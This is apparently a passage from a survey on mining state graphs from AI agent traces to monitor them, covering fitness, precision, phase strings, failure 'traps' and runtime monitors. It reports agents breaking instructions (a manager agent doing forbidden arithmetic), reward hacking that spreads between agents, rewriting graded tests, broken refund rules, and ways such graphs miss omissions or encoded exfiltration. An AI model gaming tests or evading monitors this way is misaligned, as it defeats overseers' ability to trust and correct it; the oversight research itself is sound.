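Process miners usually judge a graph by four qualities. Fitness is the share of observed behavior that the graph can replay. Precision is how well it excludes behavior that was never observed. Generalization is how well it covers new runs of the same process, which a builder can estimate by replaying traces that were not used to build the graph. Simplicity is how small and readable the graph is, often measured by its number of states.

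Cho and colleagues define the replay fitness of a trace as k/T, where T is the number of events in the trace and k is the number of those events that the graph can follow. They then average this over the traces. On the five-node graph above, the sequence read, test, submit has a fitness of 1/3 because neither "test" nor "submit" can come straight after "read".

Each of the following graphs has perfect fitness on the 100 runs, but they differ on new sequences.

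| Graph | Nodes | Allows a third round of editing and testing | Allows submitting straight after a second edit | Allows submitting before reading anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 9 | No | No | No |
| k-tails, k = 1 | 7 | No | No | No |
| Directly-follows graph | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flower model | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *flower model* has a single node and one loop for every label, drawn like petals. No graph is simpler, and it can replay any sequence of known labels, so its fitness is perfect on past and future runs, but its precision is zero. An agent that deletes every file before reading any of them fits the model as well as an agent that works carefully. A reviewer can learn only which labels exist, so a high fitness score is uninformative without a precision score.

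Adding a sixth node would let the directly-follows graph keep the third round and forbid the untested second edit. This graph would merge the two "test" nodes but keep the two "edit" nodes separate. It may well be the best graph of this agent, but the 100 traces don't prove that.

### Twelve corpora of agent traces

Cho and colleagues used the prefix-tree construction for their twelve datasets, which have between 184 and 8,337 traces each. The agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated desktops and phones, and served customers. The abstraction function used fixed rules and no language model. It labeled each step with the name of the called tool if there was one, then with an action tag or command category if available, and otherwise with the message's sender and type. They built each graph from 80% of the traces, merging states with the same last label, and replayed the other 20% on it.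 They also dropped most transitions that occurred only once, so rare deviations may be missing from the graphs.

The resulting graphs had 7 to 43 states and a fitness between 0.997 and 1.000 on the held-back traces. Each took at most about a tenth of a second to build. The 2,000 SWE-agent traces follow 1,730 different paths, yet a graph of 25 states replays almost all of their steps.

However, the graphs are small because of the abstraction function. Cho and colleagues prove that merging by last label always gives one state per label plus a starting state. Their datasets had 6 to 42 labels, so the graphs had to have 7 to 43 states, and an agent that behaved at random would produce an equally compact graph. This also largely explains why the number of states never changed when they split the data differently. The high fitness is more informative because it shows that new runs rarely contain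 a pair of neighboring labels that was absent from earlier runs.

RPNI and EDSM are automata learners that normally rely on negative examples to decide which states to keep separate.

| Dataset | Directly-follows | Alergia | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 | RPNI | EDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 (0.999) | 35 (0.999) | 75 (0.996) | 333 (0.971) | 59,510 (0.646) | 1 (1.000) |
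| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) | 25 (1.000) | 164 (1.000) | 382 (1.000) | 1 (1.000) |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 8 (1.000) | 8 (1.000) | 35 (0.965) | 96 (0.905) | 476 (0.970) | 1 (1.000) |
| τ²-Bench airline (customer service) | 18 (1.000) | 23 (0.999) | 38 (0.973) | 732 (0.773) | 6,506 (0.844) | 1 (1.000) |

*Number of states, with replay fitness on held-back traces in brackets.*

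Without negative examples, EDSM merged everything into a flower model on every dataset. RPNI kept a model close to the prefix tree, often because it reached the two-minute time limit. The headline result, that directly-follows graphs are up to 3,036 times smaller, comes from the comparison with RPNI, which was designed to use negative examples and had none. Alergia is a fairer comparison, and it needed between 1.0 and 6.0 times as many states as the directly-follows graphs for about the same fitness. Whether the extra states are a drawback depends on the graph's purpose, because a distinction that may be useful, such as "edit after credentials" versus "edit after manual", would appear in this table only as a less compact graph.

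Cho and colleagues also ran Petri net miners on ten of the datasets. The Heuristics Miner reached a fitness of at least 0.95 on all of them, with precision between 0.20 and 0.80. The Inductive Miner had nearly perfect fitness throughout, but its precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.46. These nets are fairly close to the flower model.

They measured precision differently for their own graphs, as the share of artificial traces that the graph rejects, so the results can't be compared with the miners' scores. On the datasets they tested, the graphs rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with their events shuffled. This is an easy test, because a single impossible step is enough for rejection and a long shuffled trace will nearly always contain one. A harder test removes one event from a real trace. The graphs rejected 97% of such traces for SWE-agent but only 77% for the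 airline help desk and 61% for a telecom help desk. An overseer may worry about skipped checks, and about two in five omissions would go undetected in the telecom graph.

### What a reply does to the arrows

The SWE-agent graph has another weakness, which comes from what counts as an event. Cho and colleagues give this example of a labeled trace: init, user, search, user, edit, user, execute, user, edit, user, submit. In this dataset, "user" marks a reply from the agent's environment, and one follows every action.

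The graph keeps only the last label, so the current state is always "user" when this agent chooses an action. The only arrow into "submit" therefore comes from "user", not from "edit" or "execute", and a reviewer can't tell from the graph whether the agent tested its last change. The "user" state accounts for 49.9% of all visits, and the graph is close to a flower with "user" at the center and one action on each petal. The strict alternation between "user" and actions probably also explains much of the success on shuffled traces, since shuffling breaks it immediately.

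In SWE-agent's traces, the uncertainty about the next event is 1.06 bits given the last label and 0.80 bits given the last two, which usually include the previous action. A builder can recover the missing information without a more complicated algorithm by leaving replies out of the sequence or by joining each reply to the action that caused it.

### One graph for four models

The customer service benchmark τ²-Bench includes traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues pooled the traces of all four models into one graph for each of three domains, and every graph replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the surrounding system, with its tools, tasks and prompts, shapes the structure of behavior more than the language model does.

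The pooled graph is a weak test of whether the models share transitions, because it already contains every model's transitions. A stronger test is to build a graph from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. Average fitness in that test was 0.962 for the airline domain, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The models seem to share nearly all their transitions, although a few percent of steps don't fit.

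This is convenient for anyone who monitors several models with one graph, but it also limits what the graph can show. Some arrows exist because the software allows no other next step. For example, after the retail agent looks up an order, the next event is the tool's result 100% of the time. If two models share a graph, the difference between a careful model and a reckless one must be in the arrows' probabilities or in details that the labels omit.

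### Finding a bad habit and changing the prompt

Dorsch and colleagues used process mining to improve an agent called Graf-von-Data, which answers questions about companies in the semiconductor supply chain by writing queries for a database of 33,755 facts. One of its three tools searches for an entity by keyword, another describes what the database holds about that entity, and the third runs a query. Dorsch and colleagues asked the agent 69 questions ten times each and split the 690 runs by whether the agent judged that it had succeeded.

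The two graphs had the same nodes but different percentages. In unsuccessful runs, the agent wrote a query straight after searching 14% of the time, compared with 9% in successful runs. When it did this, it was guessing at the database's structure without looking first, and it then had to repair its guesses. The team added rules to the prompt about when each action was allowed. They also told the agent about a limit of 10 cycles per question, which its prompt had never mentioned, a practical example of Gold's problem of the hidden limit. With the new prompt, premature queries fell from 10% to 5%.

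A later prompt encouraged the agent to alternate between exploring and querying. The team scored the answers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when a query returns all the right results and no wrong ones. Questions with more hops require the agent to follow more links in the database.

| Prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
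| With action rules | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With alternating phases | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The prompts helped with all but the hardest questions, where Dorsch and colleagues think the fixed steps made the agent too rigid. They changed two things at once in the first revision, so the gain may not come from the pattern in the graph. The agent's own judgment is also a doubtful way to sort runs, because its self-reported success rate fell from 69% to 65% after that revision while measured scores rose on three of the four kinds of question.

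The case study is encouraging for oversight but narrow. Comparing two graphs helped people find a habit they could describe and reduce. But the habit occurred in about one in ten cases, and the team already had a rough way to separate good runs from bad ones.

### Variation that nobody intended

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) is more relevant to safety. It divides a graph's branches into decision points, which the developer specified, and variation points, which arise because the agent is unpredictable.

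Fournier and colleagues use the example of a calculator built from three agents. One breaks a formula into operations, another has the arithmetic tools, and a manager delegates the work but is instructed not to call tools. They ran the program 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, and labeled each event with its agent and tool. They drew one graph with the Heuristics Miner and another with a method that uses the timing of events to infer which calls depend on others.

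The first graph showed occasional calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. According to the logs, the language model had sometimes added its own. More seriously, the other graph showed that in most runs the manager had done arithmetic itself, against its instructions.

This is the clearest example in this group of studies of a graph exposing forbidden conduct. It was possible partly because the labels included the agent's name. With tool names alone, the manager's additions would have looked the same as the calculator's. The breach was also so common that a reader could probably have found it in the first few traces, so the experiment doesn't test whether a graph would reveal a breach that happened once.

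Fournier and colleagues also used a language model to check whether a branch was intended. In one branch, either the calculator or the manager did the addition after a division. The model matched this to an instruction that addition comes after division and classified the branch as a decision point. But the instruction specified only the order of operations, not which agent should act. The researchers noticed this, but a less careful reader could have accepted the branch as intended.

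The first attempt at a repair gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called some. Only stricter wording in both the task and the manager's instructions confined the tool calls to the calculator, as a new graph confirmed.

The study also estimates how many runs such a graph needs. If a branch has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, it takes 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Only 122 of the 290 runs passed through the branch after division, so a rare third option there could easily have been missed.

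### Markov chains from machine-written labels

Both of those projects used tool names that a program could read directly. Shell commands are harder to label because an agent can write the same action in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* addresses the same problem in conversations by having a language model read all the sessions, write a shared vocabulary of activities, and label every turn with it.

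*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that test the security of computers. A language model proposes categories for the actions and observations across all runs and merges those that mean nearly the same. It then gives every step in each run two labels, one for the agent's action and one for what the action revealed. Alergia turns the labeled traces into a Markov chain. Each state combines an action with its result, so the replies can't come between two actions as they do in the SWE-agent graph.

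Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each and at most 20 turns per run. On one machine, a configuration mistake lets an ordinary user run any command as the administrator. The chain shows that once the agent discovered this, it took control immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. A single successful trace would show that the attack works, but not that the agent usually delays. The researchers acknowledge that the chain doesn't explain the delay.

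Some of the learned chains were too large to read comfortably, so the researchers also simplified them. For one machine they kept only the shortest routes to success and removed the loops, reducing 57 states to 7. For another they dropped the less likely transitions and collapsed groups of states that lead back to one another, reducing 41 states to 7. One of those collapsed groups contained an important step in the attack, reading a particular text file, which a reviewer of the small graph could overlook.

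The small amount of data is also a concern. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns contain no more than 400 steps, so a chain with 57 states averages at most about seven steps per state. Many of its probabilities must come from only a few observations.

Some evidence suggests that the chains capture useful knowledge. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide two small language models that are poor at this task, and ran 60 attempts for each model and type of help. Without help, the models took control of a machine in 3 and 1 attempts. When a program tracked the current state in the chain and suggested each next action, they succeeded in 17 and 23. That program also detected repetition and dead ends, so the graph may not explain all of the improvement. Giving the models the most common successful path in advance was much less effective, with 1 and 7 successes.

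Cho and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict the next event in retail help-desk traces. It was right 27.6% of the time from the trace alone, 52.2% with the full graph, and 65.1% with only the likely continuations from the current state. They chose that last format using the same dataset, so 65.1% is probably too high. Still, in both studies language models did better with a small part of the graph, chosen to fit the current situation, than with a longer summary. This may not hold for people, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have so far only planned the user studies that would test whether their chains help people understand an agent.

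## Phases, loops and failure regions in behavior graphs

The directly-follows graph of the two Django runs labeled both writing a new test and changing the program as "edit", and it did not record which files the agents had looked at. Graphectory, the representation that Liu and colleagues built for such runs, keeps both pieces of information. It labels steps partly by what the agent did earlier, and it uses a second kind of arrow to show the layout of the code.

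### How Graphectory builds a graph

Graphectory Viewer displays these graphs with one node for each distinct action. An action is a command together with its arguments, so opening a different file gives another node. The node also records whether each attempt at the action worked.

A *time edge* leads from each action to the next and carries the step number, so a reviewer can recover the exact order of the run from the graph. Counts of neighboring labels don't preserve that order. When the agent repeats an action, the time edges return to the existing node and form a loop. In the Devstral-Small run, the edit that failed twice has an edge to itself, and another edge leads from it back to an earlier view of the same file, because the agent viewed the file again.

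A *structural edge* leads from a directory to a file inside it, or from a file to a block of lines. In the other run, DeepSeek-V3 entered the directory "postgres", went back up to its parent, then found the faulty file in the neighboring directory "postgresql". The time edge out of the wrong directory runs opposite to the structural edge into it, and a program can search for such mismatches. The log also records this detour, but only as a series of path names.

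Liu and colleagues also assign each action to a phase: localization (finding the fault), patching (changing the program) or validation (checking the change). Actions such as submitting belong to none of these. For some commands, the phase depends on what the agent has already done. Running, creating or editing a test counts as validation if the agent has already changed the program. Otherwise it counts as localization, because the agent is probably trying to reproduce the bug. To settle the rules, two of the researchers and GPT-5 labeled the commands independently, and the two researchers then resolved the disagreements.

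Writing the phases in order, with a number for consecutive repeats, turns each run into a short string. The Devstral-Small run becomes L₅P₅LPV and the DeepSeek-V3 run becomes L₆P. The new test file now falls under L₅, and the second string has no V because the patch was not tested. A reviewer can search thousands of strings for runs in which no V follows the last P.

Liu and colleagues also compare the strings with the agent's instructions. SWE-agent's prompt includes instructions to find the relevant code, edit it and run tests, so the expected order is localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V). They allow the agent to return to an earlier phase, but count a run as violating the plan if it patches before localizing or never validates.

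This rule gives an awkward result in case A of the worked example. If the agent never edits the program, its change to the test file and the test run that follows both count as localization. The string then contains only L's, and the plan check flags it. But if the agent first tries an honest repair and then rewrites the test, the rewrite counts as validation, and the string becomes LPV, which matches the plan.

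### What 4,000 coding runs showed

The traces in Graphectory Viewer come from this study, in which each of the eight pairings of agent and model tried to resolve the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. Analyzing all 4,000 runs took less than four minutes.

Runs that fixed the bug almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended in localization or patching. The patterns that many runs share also differ. With Devstral-Small, SWE-agent's typical pattern was L₂PV on easy bugs that it fixed, and L₃ followed by four rounds of patching and validation on hard bugs that it failed to fix. One run attempted a text replacement in the same file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. A search for consecutive failed edits to one file finds this run immediately, whereas a reader of the log would have to scroll past all 183 attempts.

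To look for waste more systematically, the team examined a 15% sample of the graphs by hand, defined nine patterns, such as viewing overlapping parts of a file or undoing an edit that had worked, and then searched all the graphs for them. The patterns were common in successful runs too. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed more bugs than weaker models but showed more of the wasteful patterns in localization, and the size and loop counts of its graphs mostly didn't distinguish its successes from its failures. In the validation phase, the automatic rules flagged some loops as possible waste, but manual inspection found that none of them was, so a loop may mean that an agent is being careful rather than that it is stuck.

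The length of a run is just as ambiguous. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But harder bugs take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. Among runs by different agents on the same bug, the successful ones were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6.

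The order of the phases was more informative. Agents that read more before their first edit fixed more bugs, as did agents that spent more of their steps on validation. But these are correlations across only 19 agents, and stronger models may do more of everything that helps. One agent fixed 78% of the bugs with almost no validation. A missing validation phase is therefore a good reason to check a patch, but not a reliable sign that the patch is wrong.

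Mehtiyev and Assunção also show how much a phase label can leave out. On one Django bug, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude made one edit, while GPT-4 made repeated edits and produced 28 syntax errors. Their encoding captures this difference because it has separate symbols for a clean edit and for one that causes a syntax error. A string made only of L, P and V would show a long patching phase but not that the patches were broken.

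### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a run

Because the phases depend only on past steps, a monitor can build the graph while the agent works. Liu and colleagues tested this with SWE-agent. Their monitor checked for violations of the plan, repeated cycles of actions, and long stretches in one phase, such as five steps of looking around without an edit. When it found a violation or a cycle, it deleted the latest step from the agent's history and told the agent to follow the plan or choose a decisive next step. When it found a long stretch in one phase, it kept the history and added advice.

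The team picked 153 tasks on which an unmonitored run had shown such problems and ran each three more times without the monitor. They kept the 86 on which the problems recurred in at least two runs.

| Model | Tasks | Bugs fixed | Average steps | Runs with cycles | Runs violating the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
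| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

*Results without and with the monitor.*

The percentages for fixed bugs amount to only about ten more bugs in total. The comparison also favors the monitor. An unmonitored task counted as fixed only if all its problematic runs fixed the bug, and the researchers had chosen those runs because they went badly. The finding that monitored runs were shorter is probably more reliable, especially for Devstral-Small.

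Cycles may have dropped partly because the monitor deletes the step that completes a cycle and updates the graph to match. Deleting steps also matters for oversight, because a reviewer would want to know if an agent tried to submit an untested patch and the monitor blocked it. The original step should therefore stay in a separate log. Some agents still skipped the tests after the monitor prompted them to run some. Liu and colleagues suspect that these agents had judged their patches good enough already.

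### Where successful and failed runs go

Graphectory's phases reflect an idea of how a programmer ought to work. In TraceGraph, Nian and colleagues instead use the results of the runs to find the good and bad parts of a graph. They first form the states without information about which model took a step or whether the run succeeded, then add the results.

Let R_b be the set of runs that visit state b, let y_r be 1 if run r succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let ȳ be the average over all runs of the task. The score of the state is

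s_b = (Σ_{r ∈ R_b} y_r + ½) / (|R_b| + 1) − ȳ.

The ½ and the 1 keep states with few visits from getting extreme scores. If half of all runs succeed, a state visited by a single failed run scores 0.5/2 − 0.5 = −0.25, while a state visited by nine failed runs scores 0.5/10 − 0.5 = −0.45.

The scores then spread between neighboring states. In TraceGraph, two states are neighbors if they have a step in common, which usually marks a turning point. Annotators judged that 82 of 100 crossings between states at such steps involved a change of strategy or phase, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps. With v as the list of current scores, s as the original scores and P as the matrix of links between neighbors, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, the update is

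v ← αPᵀv + (1 − α)s.

Nian and colleagues set α to 0.65, start from v = s, and repeat the update 24 times. The idea is that a state surrounded by failure is probably part of a bad region even if few runs visited it. But spreading scores can also hide a bad state. For example, if two states are linked only to each other and have original scores of −0.10 and +0.30, the updates change their scores to about +0.06 and +0.14. The first state now looks better than average, although runs did worse than average there.

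States in the top quarter of the positive scores form the *productive cores*, and states in the bottom quarter of the negative scores are *traps*. Nian and colleagues record whether each run reaches a core (access), whether it enters a trap, and whether it reaches a core after visiting a trap (repair). The table shows how much more common each event was in successful runs than in failed ones.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Access | Trap | Repair |
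|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPBench | Combining many tools | +21.6 | −16.6 | +2.0 |
| Search | Answering questions from the web | +46.8 | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | +76.9 | +6.5 | +11.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | +51.9 | −40.1 | +3.2 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | +68.9 | −12.4 | +0.6 |

*Difference in percentage points. MCPBench grades runs on a scale, so its figures weight each run by its grade.*

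The access column is less informative than it looks because a large positive difference is almost guaranteed. Cores are defined as the places where successful runs went, and Nian and colleagues computed them from the same runs. They present the map as a description, not as a way to predict whether new runs will succeed.

The trap column is more surprising. In customer service, successful runs mostly stayed out of traps, perhaps because a wrong refund or booking is hard to undo. In software repair, successful runs entered traps at least as often as failed runs, allowing for the margin of error, but were more likely to get out, like a programmer who breaks something and then fixes it.

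### Using traps to trigger help

Nian and colleagues then tested whether the map could help a live agent. They stored the features of trap states and built a detector that fires when an agent is about to edit or submit in a state that looks more like a trap than a successful state. When the detector fired, they copied the agent's workspace and conversation and continued from the copy in three ways. The baseline changed nothing. The second version raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, from 0.6 to 0.9. The third kept the original temperature but added an instruction to reread the evidence and make one small change.

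They used three newer models on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the detector produced 616 usable cases. The baseline fixed the bug in 40.4% of them, the higher temperature in 43.5% and the note in 42.9%. The gain from the higher temperature was about 19 extra fixes, with a one-sided p-value of 0.016, while the gain from the note could more easily be chance (p = 0.064). Qwen3.6 benefited more from the note, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the higher temperature.

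In one case, the note made the result worse. GLM-5.1 fixed a Django bug both without help and at the higher temperature, but with the note it focused on a single example and wrote a patch that broke three previously passing tests.

The experiment did not test a higher temperature at states outside traps. It might help just as much at a random step, so the 3.1-point gain doesn't establish that the map identified the right moments to intervene. The traps were also not very hard to escape, since agents with no help still fixed two in five bugs after entering one.

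### Is a trap dangerous?

Nian and colleagues warn against treating cores as good actions and traps as bad ones. To check whether agents in trap states are stuck or doing something wrong, as the name suggests, two annotators looked at 50 trap states and 50 core states without knowing how the runs had ended. They judged 34% of the core states to be productive progress, compared with 16% of the traps, and described 36% of the traps as exploration. In one of these, an agent was reading scattered parts of a file without settling on a fix, which may waste time but does no damage.

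The opposite problem is more serious for safety, because misconduct can lead to success. Suppose all six runs in case A concern the same bug, half of all runs on that bug succeed, and the grader uses the test file that the agent rewrote. If rewriting the file forms its own state, all six runs that visit it count as successes. The state's original score is 6.5/7 − 0.5, or +0.43, and it may well be classed as a productive core, in which case the map would direct other agents towards cheating.

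Success is a poor measure of good conduct, even when nobody tampers with the grader. *Failure as a Process* describes evidence from the AgentLens study that many passing runs succeed through fragile trial and error. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example with explicit rules. It builds a small state graph in which each state has an estimated risk that the run will soon fail. The method adapts Alergia to compare how often runs fail after two histories, rather than which labels come next.

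Huang and colleagues then checked 359 customer service runs in a simulated shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failed runs. Six of the successful runs broke the refund rule. A graph colored by failure risk couldn't have revealed these cases on its own, and they found them by combining the graph with a program that tracked each rule. They also checked every violation against the original trace, because the graph allows paths that no run took.

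Failure graphs also miss some kinds of failure. In the same project, AI reviewers labeled what went wrong in a sample of 500 failed runs and recorded how it appeared in the graph. Repeated repairs that didn't work appeared as a loop or a visible change of state in 116 of 119 cases. But when an agent solved only part of a problem, the graph did not separate the solved part from the unsolved part in 70 of 113 cases. In one run, an agent trying to restore picture messaging on a phone kept troubleshooting but never switched on roaming. The graph showed the loops, but the missing step could be identified only from the underlying records.

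### Following the data instead of the clock

Every graph so far connects steps in the order they happened. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentTrails* that this order can mislead, because neighboring steps may be unrelated and a step near the end may depend on a file from near the beginning. Their system instead draws arrows to show the flow of data.

The graph has one kind of node for tool calls and another for the things they use or produce, such as files, tables and numbers. AgentTrails collects identifying strings from each result, such as a file name or web address. If a later call mentions one of them, the program draws an arrow from the earlier result to that call. It stores weaker matches, such as a value that appears in one result and again in a later request, as candidates. A language model reviews the candidates and may suggest changes to the graph, but the program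 rejects any that would make data flow backwards in time. The viewer lets readers tell exact matches from the model's suggestions.

In a physics example, an agent had to calculate a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log lists the calculations one after another. In the data graph, several independent quantities lead into one constant, which feeds two separate energy calculations that both lead to the answer. A reviewer can use the graph to check whether the answer depends on the earlier results.

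To compare runs, AgentTrails merges calls with similar tools, inputs, outputs and origins into one node, then counts how many runs support each node and arrow. Two runs can therefore share nodes even if they did the same work in a different order. In a demonstration with three runs of a genetics task, the best-scoring run followed a direct path from the data to the analysis, while the other two had extra calls on side branches. Wu and colleagues suggest that structures supported by few runs may be harmless detours or anomalies.

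This is the first design here that suits case C. The data graph can connect the credentials directly to the web request, however many ordinary steps separate them, and nobody has to label the file as secret beforehand. But the connection is not guaranteed, because the file's contents would probably count as weaker evidence, and an agent that encoded them before sending would leave no matching text. A reviewer would also have to notice an arrow supported by three runs out of 1,000.

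AgentTrails is still a prototype. Wu and colleagues had marked the 234 correct dependencies in ten traces by hand, but hadn't finished measuring how many of them the system recovers. They haven't tested it on large collections or with users.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Pooling runs into one graph treats them as separate attempts at similar work. But agents in a team can influence one another, and then the important pattern may not be in any single run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

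In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

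Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated from the start. Among the others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

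The study didn't use state graphs, and the nodes in these networks are agents, not kinds of steps. A program flagged suspicious code, language models checked the flags without knowing which condition the agent was in, and Vaid compared the conditions. The evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

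A state graph of the same runs would probably miss the spread of cheating, because honest and dishonest agents take the same steps: they read the record, write code, run the tests and submit. Even if the graph had a label for cheating, its pooled counts would show how common cheating was but not how it spread between agents. A search for copied text might also miss the spread, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code.

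A builder could add arrows between runs, from one agent's submission to every agent that later read it. Those arrows would show exposure but not influence, since two connected agents might cheat for the same unrelated reason. Vaid could distinguish the two by changing what agents saw while keeping the task the same. Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

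## Why an unusual run is not the same as an unsafe run

When Vaid showed agents a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. A tool that flags unusual runs would have flagged the honest agents, because they were the minority. Many tools measure how unusual a run is because this is easy to do from traces, but reviewers want to know whether the run did harm.

### Rules, habits, failure and harm

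A run can break a written rule, depart from a graph of earlier runs, fail at its task or cause harm. These often occur together, but each can occur without the other three.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitor for agents and self-driving cars, gives the example of a traffic rule. After a light turns green, a car with a clear road must start moving within ten seconds. A car that takes eleven seconds breaks the rule, but it still arrives and hurts nobody. If it always takes that long, the delay is also usual for that car.

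Departures from a graph can also be harmless. Cho and colleagues kept finding new commands in SWE-agent's traces until they had processed about 1,200 traces. One was "deactivate", which switches off a Python environment. A graph built from the first few hundred traces might not include this command, so a run could look unusual because of a routine cleanup step.

Failed runs, however, often look normal. In the same dataset, 56% of the failures were short runs. In nearly all of these, the agent ended the run in the usual way by submitting a patch, but the patch didn't fix the bug.

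A run can do harm even when the agent follows its rules, behaves as usual and completes its task. Suppose a coding agent has permission to empty the temporary folder and does so in many runs. In one run it fixes the bug, empties the folder and destroys a user's only copy of some notes. In Case B of the worked example, deleting a directory straight after reading it departs from the pattern of the other 999 runs, but a reviewer can't tell whether the deletion did any damage without knowing what the directory contained.

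### Replay and alignment

Replay, the simplest form of conformance checking, gave the sequence "read, test, submit" a fitness of only 1/3 on the five-node graph of 100 coding runs. This makes the run look worse than it is, since adding one edit would make it fit perfectly.

Alignment corrects this by searching for the path through the graph that is closest to the trace. The program can match an event to a step on the path, skip an event that doesn't fit, or insert a step that the trace lacks. Each skip or insertion usually costs 1. The fitness is then

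1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (number of events + length of the shortest complete path).

The denominator is the cost of matching nothing. In the example, the best alignment inserts one "edit" at a cost of 1. The trace has three events and the shortest path (read, edit, submit) has three steps, so the denominator is 6 and the fitness is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Alignment also shows which step is missing, which is more useful to a reviewer than the score. However, the search can take much more computation than replay.

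The diagnosis isn't always unique, however. Suppose the agent's sequence is read, edit, edit, test, submit, and the graph has no arrow from "edit" to itself. The program can repair the sequence by skipping one edit or by inserting a test between the two. Each repair counts as one change, so the score doesn't show whether the agent made an extra edit or left out a test.

### Who decides what is normal?

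The result of either method depends on where the model came from. In that corpus of 100 runs, ten submitted a patch without testing it. The mined graph has an arrow from "edit" to "submit" because of those ten runs, so they conform to it. If someone instead writes a rule that every edit must be tested before submission, all ten runs break it.

Misconduct that is common enough therefore becomes part of the standard in a mined graph. In most runs of Fournier and colleagues' calculator, the manager did arithmetic, which it was forbidden to do. A check against a graph of all the runs would have passed these violations and might have flagged the few runs in which the manager obeyed. SWE-agent's traces have a similar problem with competence. About 84% of the runs that Cho and colleagues tested failed, so a typical run in that graph is a failed one.

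One remedy is to build the graph only from good runs. When Cho and colleagues built separate graphs for SWE-agent's successes and failures, the successes used 9 states and 16 transitions, while the failures used all 25 states and 60 transitions. A graph of the successes would exclude a lot of what the failing agents did. But many of the states that only failures reached came from odd formats in the tools' output, not from distinctive decisions by the agent. In the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench, the two graphs had the same structure and differed only in how often agents took each transition. Someone also has to decide which runs are good, and passing the task isn't enough, because agents can break a rule and still pass, as in the earlier example of customer service agents that broke the refund rule.

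Written models avoid this circularity but cover only the behavior their writers foresaw. They can also mark good work as faulty, as with the coding agent that fixed 78% of its bugs with almost no validation.

### The surprise of a step

Replay fitness can't distinguish good runs from bad ones if nearly every run scores 1. This happened in Cho and colleagues' study, where fitness alone predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

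They therefore also used the probabilities on the arrows. The surprise of a step is the negative logarithm of its probability given the current state. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. To avoid infinite surprise at a step that never occurred in the training data, they add 1 to every count:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|),

surprise = −log₂ P(a | q).

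Here C(q, a) is the number of times label a followed state q, C(q) is the total number of steps out of q, and |A| is the number of labels. The 100 coding runs have four labels and 130 steps out of "edit", so the denominator is 134.

| Step after "edit" | Times observed | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | 120 | 121/134 = 0.903 | 0.15 bits |
| submit | 10 | 11/134 = 0.082 | 3.6 bits |
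| read | 0 | 1/134 = 0.007 | 7.1 bits |

One of the two Django runs reread a file after changing it, which is sensible. The surprise for this step is about twice that for submitting an untested patch, only because no run in this small corpus did it.

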